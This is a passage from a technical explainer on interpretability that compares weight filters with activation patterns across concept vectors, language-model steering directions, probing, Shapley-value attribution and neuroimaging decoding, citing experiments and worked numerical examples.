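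Like the residual criterion, the guarantee covers only linear prediction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used LEACE while training an image model to remove information about the background of bird photographs from a middle layer. A new linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59. (AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.) Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. The mean activations for the two backgrounds had become equal, but their covariances still differed, and later layers could use that difference.

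### Concept vectors in image networks

The clearest tests of patterns as concept directions come from image networks, where researchers can insert a concept and observe how the activations change. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction for a concept in one layer, usually the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues compared CAVs of this usual kind, called filter CAVs, with pattern CAVs in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

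They inserted a timestamp into 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer data set, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in another. A third data set contained artificial birds of ten classes, each defined by one part, such as the wings or beak, with the other parts chosen at random. For each image, they computed the activations with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and all three data sets, the pattern CAVs were closer to this direction than the filter CAVs, while the filter CAVs separated the examples better.

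Their two-dimensional example shows how large the angle can be. The concept lies along (1, 0), and the noise consists of a distractor with variance 1 along (sin τ, cos τ) plus independent noise with variance σ² in each dimension. The filter with the least noise for a given response to the concept points along

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

For τ = 45 degrees, the filter is 18 degrees away from the concept direction if σ² = 1 and 40 degrees away if σ² = 0.1. Less noisy data therefore makes the filter a worse estimate of the concept direction, because the filter can cancel more of the distractor.

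TCAV uses CAVs to test whether a network relies on a concept. It takes the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the class score for each example with the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of these examples for which the dot product is positive, and a score of 0.5 indicates no influence. In another two-dimensional example, the model has weights (1, −1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), so the concept can't affect the output. The pattern CAV's sensitivity is zero at every angle of the distractor, but the filter CAV's sensitivity changes with the angle.

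The artificial birds provide the opposite case, since a network can recognise a class only from its defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, a distance of at most 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached this maximum in all three networks, and filter CAVs only in ResNet18. But the distance is the same whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a CAV that always pointed the wrong way would also reach the maximum.

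Researchers also use CAVs for model correction. They retrain the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, so that it stops relying on an unwanted shortcut. To test the correction, they insert the shortcut into every test image and measure accuracy.

| Network and shortcut | With shortcut: uncorrected | Best filter CAV | Pattern CAV | Clean images: uncorrected | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
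| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18, sticking plaster | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, sticking plaster | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The pattern CAV did best in three of the four comparisons with an artificial shortcut, though it sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. It didn't help with sticking plasters, a real artefact in the skin images, but these two networks already hardly depended on plasters. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the explanation dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern CAV, and to between 0.54 and 0.60 with the filter CAVs.

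Fel and colleagues also found that mean differences worked better than the probes they tested for this kind of correction. In their training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, the model was 51.6% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalising the model's reliance on the direction of the mean difference between backgrounds raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. They estimated the direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds so that the bird could not affect the difference.

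Pahde and colleagues recommend filters when the task is to decide whether a concept is present.

### An inner product that turns reading into steering

Mean differences require examples with and without the concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive steering vectors from the model's output words instead. A language model turns a context into a final vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y is the next word is proportional to exp(λ^T γ(y)).

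They define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences between the paired word vectors all point in one direction, γ_W, that direction is a filter for the context. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of λ^T γ_W. Unlike a trained probe, γ_W does not pick up correlated concepts. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender might rely on signs of French.

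A steering vector λ_W should raise this concept and leave alone every concept that can vary independently of it. For such a concept Z, this means

λ_W^T γ_W > 0 and λ_W^T γ_Z = 0.

These are the conditions we met for several neurons, where each filter responds to its own pattern and to no other.

Suppose the word direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context raises both by 1, since its dot product with each direction is 1. Adding (1, −1) raises gender by 1 and leaves French unchanged.

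To find such vectors without listing every concept, Park and colleagues look for a causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. They can't rely on the ordinary inner product because training doesn't determine the angles between vectors. If we multiply all word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the inverse transpose of A, the angles can change but every probability stays the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which the ordinary inner product is the causal one.

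If the causal inner product of two word directions is γ_W^T M γ_Z, the steering vector is λ_W = M γ_W. Park and colleagues use M = Cov(γ)^-1, the inverse covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the example, if words vary independently along the two concept directions with variance 1, then

Cov(γ) = [2, 1; 1, 1] and Cov(γ)^-1 (1, 0) = (1, −1),

which is the steering vector we wanted.

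Here too, the choice of metric determines the pattern. By the earlier result on shortest patterns, Cov(γ)^-1 γ_W has the direction of the shortest vector v with v^T γ_W = 1 if we measure squared length by v^T Cov(γ) v. This squared length is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change that v makes to the words' scores. So the causal inner product selects the vector that changes the concept by a given amount while keeping that variance as small as possible. The covariance pattern, Cov(λ) γ_W, depends on how contexts vary and not on the vocabulary, so it can point in a different direction.

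The result assumes that every word pair for a concept has the same direction and that there are enough independently variable concepts to span the space. It also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, whether it is French is independent of its gender, or at least uncorrelated with it. Even then, one free number remains for each dimension of the space. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1. For the concepts that span the space, this choice affects only the length of the steering vectors, but it can change the angles between other concepts.

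In experiments with LLaMA-2, they report that the causal inner product respects the structure of meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions in this work and a related paper occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. If so, perpendicularity is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning, though this doesn't affect the theorems. The theorems concern the final vector before the output. Most steering takes place in middle layers, and the remaining layers can transform whatever we add.

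### Which direction detects and which one steers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared probes and mean differences on 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

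| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference steered better in all four layers. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both directions had length 1 and Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method and concept. The mean difference still scored far below asking for the concept in the prompt, and also below their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

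Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, already use one vector to detect each feature and another to add it. Choosing the features that best detected a concept raised the autoencoders' detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and come close to a fine-tuning baseline by choosing and labelling features differently. Their result doesn't affect the comparison between probes and mean differences.

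Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between as well. Their family is

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)^-1 Δμ,

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and the number λ (not Park's context vector) sets how much to ignore it. For h = (z + e, e) with var(e) = 1, this gives (1 + λ, −1). A λ near zero gives the filter (1, −1), λ = 1 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives almost exactly the direction of the pattern (1, 0).

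They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, because a direction could otherwise seem better just by disturbing the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same held for 59 of the 60 combinations in a test over ten layers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two endpoints, although it concerns directions calculated from a formula, not trained probes.

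The mean difference was not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction matched those used for steering. There is no general reason to expect the mean difference to be exactly optimal. In the final layer, the side effect of a small push v is about half the variance of v^T γ(y) over the words the model predicts, a quantity much like the squared length in Park and colleagues' metric. The mean difference does not account for this variance.

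Filters and patterns also transfer differently from one model to another. If a matrix A maps hidden states to new coordinates, a pattern a becomes Aa, but a filter w must become A⁻ᵀw for its scores to stay the same. Two models usually have hidden states of different sizes, so A has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a separate map in each direction and transferred probes with the transpose of the target-to-source map. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Mean differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds set beforehand.

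## Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data

For the inputs (y + e, e) and the filter (1, −1), raising the second input by 1 while holding the first fixed lowers the output by 1. Yet the second entry of the pattern is 0, because that input has no association with y. Both statements are correct, and much of the disagreement over criteria is about which one an explanation should report. The two positions take their names from the title of a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

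### The case for association

In the April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues list three purposes of explanations: checking a model and its training data, discovering relationships in science, and finding out what to change to get a better outcome. They argue that for each purpose, people assume a highlighted input is associated with the target, the real quantity the model predicts. A suppressor has no such association, so a method that highlights it can lead people to a false conclusion. They therefore regard the statistical association property as necessary for all three purposes, though not sufficient.

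One example is a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute. Suppose a test score measures ability y plus an advantage e that one group has for unrelated reasons, and a second input, the protected attribute, records e. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the advantage from the score, leaving y. An auditor who sees the large weight and deletes the attribute leaves the model with y + e, which favours that group.

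The premise that every purpose requires association is weak, because a developer who wants to remove unused inputs has to know every input the model uses, including suppressors. Haufe and colleagues mention this case and accept that no single explanation can answer every user's question.

The property also works poorly for inputs that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads. Neither flip alone is associated with the label, so under this property neither can be assigned importance, even though together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough, which makes the property hard to keep as a general requirement.

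### The intervention argument

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of a real object from the number entered into a program. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. Entering 50 instead of 40 as a person's age can change the output, but it doesn't make the person older or raise their blood pressure.

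To measure an input's effect, we can therefore set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they do in the whole population, ignoring their correlation with the input we set. We don't need to know how the features influence each other in the world. By this standard the suppressor matters, because changing it changes the output.

Haufe and colleagues reply, for an almost identical example, that interventions on the suppressor would not even affect the model's output. That is true of a different intervention, one that changes the nuisance itself. If the nuisance rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If only the second input rises by 1, because of a typing error or a faulty sensor, the output falls by 1. An explanation that gives the second input zero describes the first case correctly but not the second.

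To know how the output would change if a feature changed in the world and the other features responded, we need the causal relations between the inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works this out for linear models with two correlated inputs. If the correlation comes only from a common cause, changing one input does not affect the other, and the causal answer matches that of Janzing and colleagues. If each input influences the other, the causal answer matches the one we get from the correlations in the data.

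### Two kinds of Shapley value

Much of this argument is about Shapley values. To calculate them, we reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. The dispute is over how to fill in the inputs we haven't revealed yet. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, while the observational version draws them only from cases that share the values already revealed.

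For a linear model, the interventional value of input i is w_i (x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the mean of that input. If y and e are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1, the values for the input (4, 3) are (4, −3), the same as gradient times input.

In the observational version, revealing the first input raises the expected output from 0 to 2, the average we found earlier for cases with x_1 = 4. Revealing the second then lowers it to 1. In the other order, revealing the second input leaves the expected output at 0, and revealing the first raises it to 1. Averaging each input's changes over the two orders gives (1.5, −0.5).

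So the suppressor gets a share even in the version that Chen and colleagues call true to the data. Once we know that the first input is 4, learning that the nuisance is 3 lowers our estimate of y. Martin and Haufe explain this effect, called collider bias, with a blood test. A patient's glucose G depends on the carbohydrates C eaten at breakfast, in grams, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

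G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + noise.

Without the noise, a reading of 129 fits both a diabetic who ate 10 grams of carbohydrates and a healthy patient who ate 110. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, and the observational Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative. Someone who read these values as causal effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

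The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, sets the already revealed inputs by hand instead of only observing them. If we set the glucose value ourselves, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so we can't learn anything about diabetes from breakfast. If the second input is a cause of the first, cc-Shapley gives (1.5, 0) for the input (4, 3). It also gives each coin flip in the earlier example a non-zero share, which the one-at-a-time approach could not.

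This definition requires us to know the causal graph, which observational data generally don't reveal. The shares also no longer add up to the output. Because the definition contains the target but no trained model, a good model and a poor one would get the same explanation. That is reasonable if we want to learn about diabetes, but not if we want to find out what is wrong with a particular classifier.

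### When two inputs are copies

Duplicated inputs challenge both positions. Let x_1 = x_2 = y, with mean zero. As we saw, many filters recover y exactly, but all of them have the pattern (1, 1). The table compares four of these filters for y = 2. Its last column shows what happens if the second sensor fails and reports 0.

| Filter | Estimated signal | Attribution | Observational Shapley values | Output for (2, 0) |
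|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (5, −4) | (2, 2) | (10, −8) | (1, 1) | 10 |

The estimated signal is the same in every row because the pattern depends only on the inputs and outputs. Any model with the same outputs on these data, even a nonlinear one, has the same covariance pattern. The map therefore stays the same if retraining moves the weight from one copy to the other. A surgeon would want this stability, since tissue at both locations carries the signal even if the classifier uses only one.

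For the same reason, the signal map can't show how the models differ outside the data. If independent errors of variance 1 later appear in the two sensors, they add a variance of 41 to the output of the filter (5, −4), but only 0.5 to the output of (1/2, 1/2). You can see this risk from the weights, but the two filters look equally safe in the signal map.

Janzing and colleagues argue against the observational approach with a binary version of the example. The model is f = x_1, and its two inputs are copies of each other, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The observational approach attributes half of the output's deviation from its mean, x_1/2 − 1/4, to the unused second input. The interventional approach attributes 0 to it. They consider the observational result a mistake because changing the second input could never change the output.

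Chen and colleagues show the same effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with the inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect when a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, even after someone has removed the feature.

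The attribution w ⊙ a y, where a is the covariance pattern, gives an input a share only if the model uses it and it covaries with the output. The unused copy gets nothing because its weight is zero, and the suppressor in (y + e, e) gets nothing because its pattern entry is zero. But the attribution is not stable under retraining, because it changes whenever weight shifts between copies.

### Edits that leave the data

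Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the data can object that the last column of the table describes a case that never occurred in training. When inputs are exact copies of each other, changing only one always creates such a case, and the model's output for it may be an accident of training.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when we alter the input, and the alterations must be of a kind used in training. For example, if we test an explanation by hiding parts of the input, we should also have hidden parts of the input during training.

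For the copies, this requirement removes the ambiguity during training. Suppose we independently replace each copy with 0 half of the time. The filters in the table no longer give equal outputs on the training data, and least squares now selects one filter, (2/3, 2/3). Training now also determines how the model responds to a missing sensor. But this doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained, and the retrained filter no longer returns y when both sensors work.

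"What the model uses" is also imprecise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One removes the highest-ranked inputs, as the degradation test does; another keeps only those inputs; and a third checks conservation, which many methods satisfy by design.

### How often weights mislead

Both sides agree that weights can mislead someone looking for the signal. The practical importance of the dispute depends on how often this happens. Interpreting weights is common. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* reports that most earlier studies in its field interpreted regression weights or selected features.

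Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, suspected that the published warnings relied on unusually noisy examples. They took recordings from electrodes implanted in one patient with epilepsy, who was resting with eyes closed, divided them into two invented conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. This gave them real noise and a signal whose location they knew. They added the signal to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels, at 15 different strengths.

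They trained a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard linear classifier, and a version of multiple kernel learning (MKL) that favours solutions with few channels. The table gives the average cosine between the weights and the true signal.

| Classifier | Every time point in every channel | One value per channel |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| MKL | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The classifiers ranked channels without signal highly mainly when the signal was weak, and rarely placed them in the top ten. Testing each channel separately, an alternative, produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a stand-in for the signal, but that it is hard to tell whether this holds for a given data set.

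The results are good evidence that a weight map can be meaningful, but the per-channel similarities are less impressive than they look. The SVM's channel values are averages of absolute weights, so they can't have the wrong sign. If the signal were equally strong in every channel that contained it, a map with the same value in all 38 channels would have an average similarity of about 0.69 across the tested cases.

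The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda varied the strength and spread of the signal but not the correlation of the noise between channels, which creates suppressors. In linear discriminant analysis, a stronger signal doesn't change the direction of the weights, so the classifier with weights (1, 2) keeps that ratio however far apart the class means are. With 116 trials and about 38,000 values per trial, some of the false positives for weak signals probably came from chance differences between trials.

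So we have no general rate at which weights mislead. In the language-model probes discussed earlier, the weights were usually far from the pattern.

### Which question each criterion answers

Chen and colleagues propose that the choice should depend on the application, and illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. Simulated applicants changed up to ten of their features to the average value, in the order given by each kind of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional order. For a linear model this result is nearly true by definition, for the same reason that the degradation test favours the identity. The result also concerns only the bank's prediction, not whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay.

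The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group, including genes to which the lasso gave zero weight.

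Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads the weights over correlated genes. With this model, interventional values worked about as well as observational ones had. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities behind the observational values took six hours. Changing the model can be easier than changing the explanation if the aim is to learn about the data. But spreading credit over correlated genes doesn't cancel suppressors, and it may give credit to a gene that deserves none.

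In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) take the similar but more general view that methods disagree because they define "contribution" differently. Their method uses oblique projections to isolate each input's part of a network's predictions, leaving a remainder for interactions. This split is unique as long as no part of the prediction could be attributed equally well to one input or to the others.

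For a linear neuron with inputs (y + e, e), the only such split of y is (y + e) − e, so the input (4, 3) again gets (4, −3). When two inputs are exact copies, the uniqueness condition fails, and the projection formula assigns zero to each copy and leaves the whole output in the remainder. Caicedo and colleagues are right about the source of the disagreement, but a unique answer under one definition doesn't show that the definition fits the user's question.

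The table matches some common questions to the information that answers them, using the suppressor in (y + e, e) as the example.

| Question | What answers it | Answer for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Could we measure y here? | Pattern | No |
| What happens to the output if this number alone rises by 1? | Weight | It falls by 1 |
| What happens to the output if the nuisance rises by 1 in the world? | Weights and knowledge of where the nuisance enters | Nothing |
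| Can we drop this input? | Retraining without it | Only by losing accuracy |
| Would changing this feature change the target? | Causal knowledge or an experiment | No |

Researchers still disagree about which question people usually have in mind when they look at a heatmap. Chen and colleagues think most applications aim to explain the model itself. Haufe and colleagues think most users want to draw conclusions about the target, even when they say they are checking the model. This is partly an empirical question about users, and neither side can answer it with its examples.

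### Questions that need both

Checking a model for shortcuts requires information about both the model and the data. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark that has no association with the class but helps the model remove unwanted variation from the image. Attribution methods may highlight it just as they would a watermark that reveals the class. Correcting a model that uses the first kind of watermark would be unnecessary and could lower its accuracy. Such a model also doesn't necessarily do worse on images without the watermark. In the two-input example, e = 0 gives the input (y, 0), and the filter still returns y. The filter fails if the second input keeps varying but no longer affects the first, since the output is then y − e.

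Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show how to combine information from patterns and filters. A pattern indicates whether a brain measurement is associated with the experimental condition, and a filter indicates, roughly, whether the measurement still helps to predict the condition once we know all the others. The conclusions we can draw also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus that the experimenters assign at random or a response that follows the brain activity.

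| Associated with the condition | Helps given the other measurements | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Context | Context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

Suppressors are in the third row. Weichwald and colleagues say that suppressors "provide brain state context" and object to calling them confounds, because they contain real information about how the brain works. The second row shows the opposite error. If a stimulus changes one region, which then changes another, the second region may add nothing to the prediction, so someone who reads only the filter would miss the stimulus's real effect on that region.

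The first column alone supports a clear causal conclusion only for stimuli. If activity comes before a response and is associated with it, a pattern can't show whether the activity causes the response or a hidden process causes both.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from 18 people who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms over the sensorimotor areas, the visual areas, or both appeared to be direct effects of the instruction. Rhythms in some higher areas, including the precuneus, were associated with the instruction but did not improve the prediction, so the instruction seems to have affected them through other brain processes.

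These rules also fail for exact copies. If a stimulus produces x_1 = x_2 = y, both measurements are associated with it, but neither adds information about it once we know the other. The second row therefore classifies both as indirect effects, although at least one must be direct if nothing else was measured. Weichwald and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, the assumption that the causal structure explains every independence in the data. Neighbouring pixels and electrodes are rarely exact copies, but they can be too similar to tell apart with limited data.
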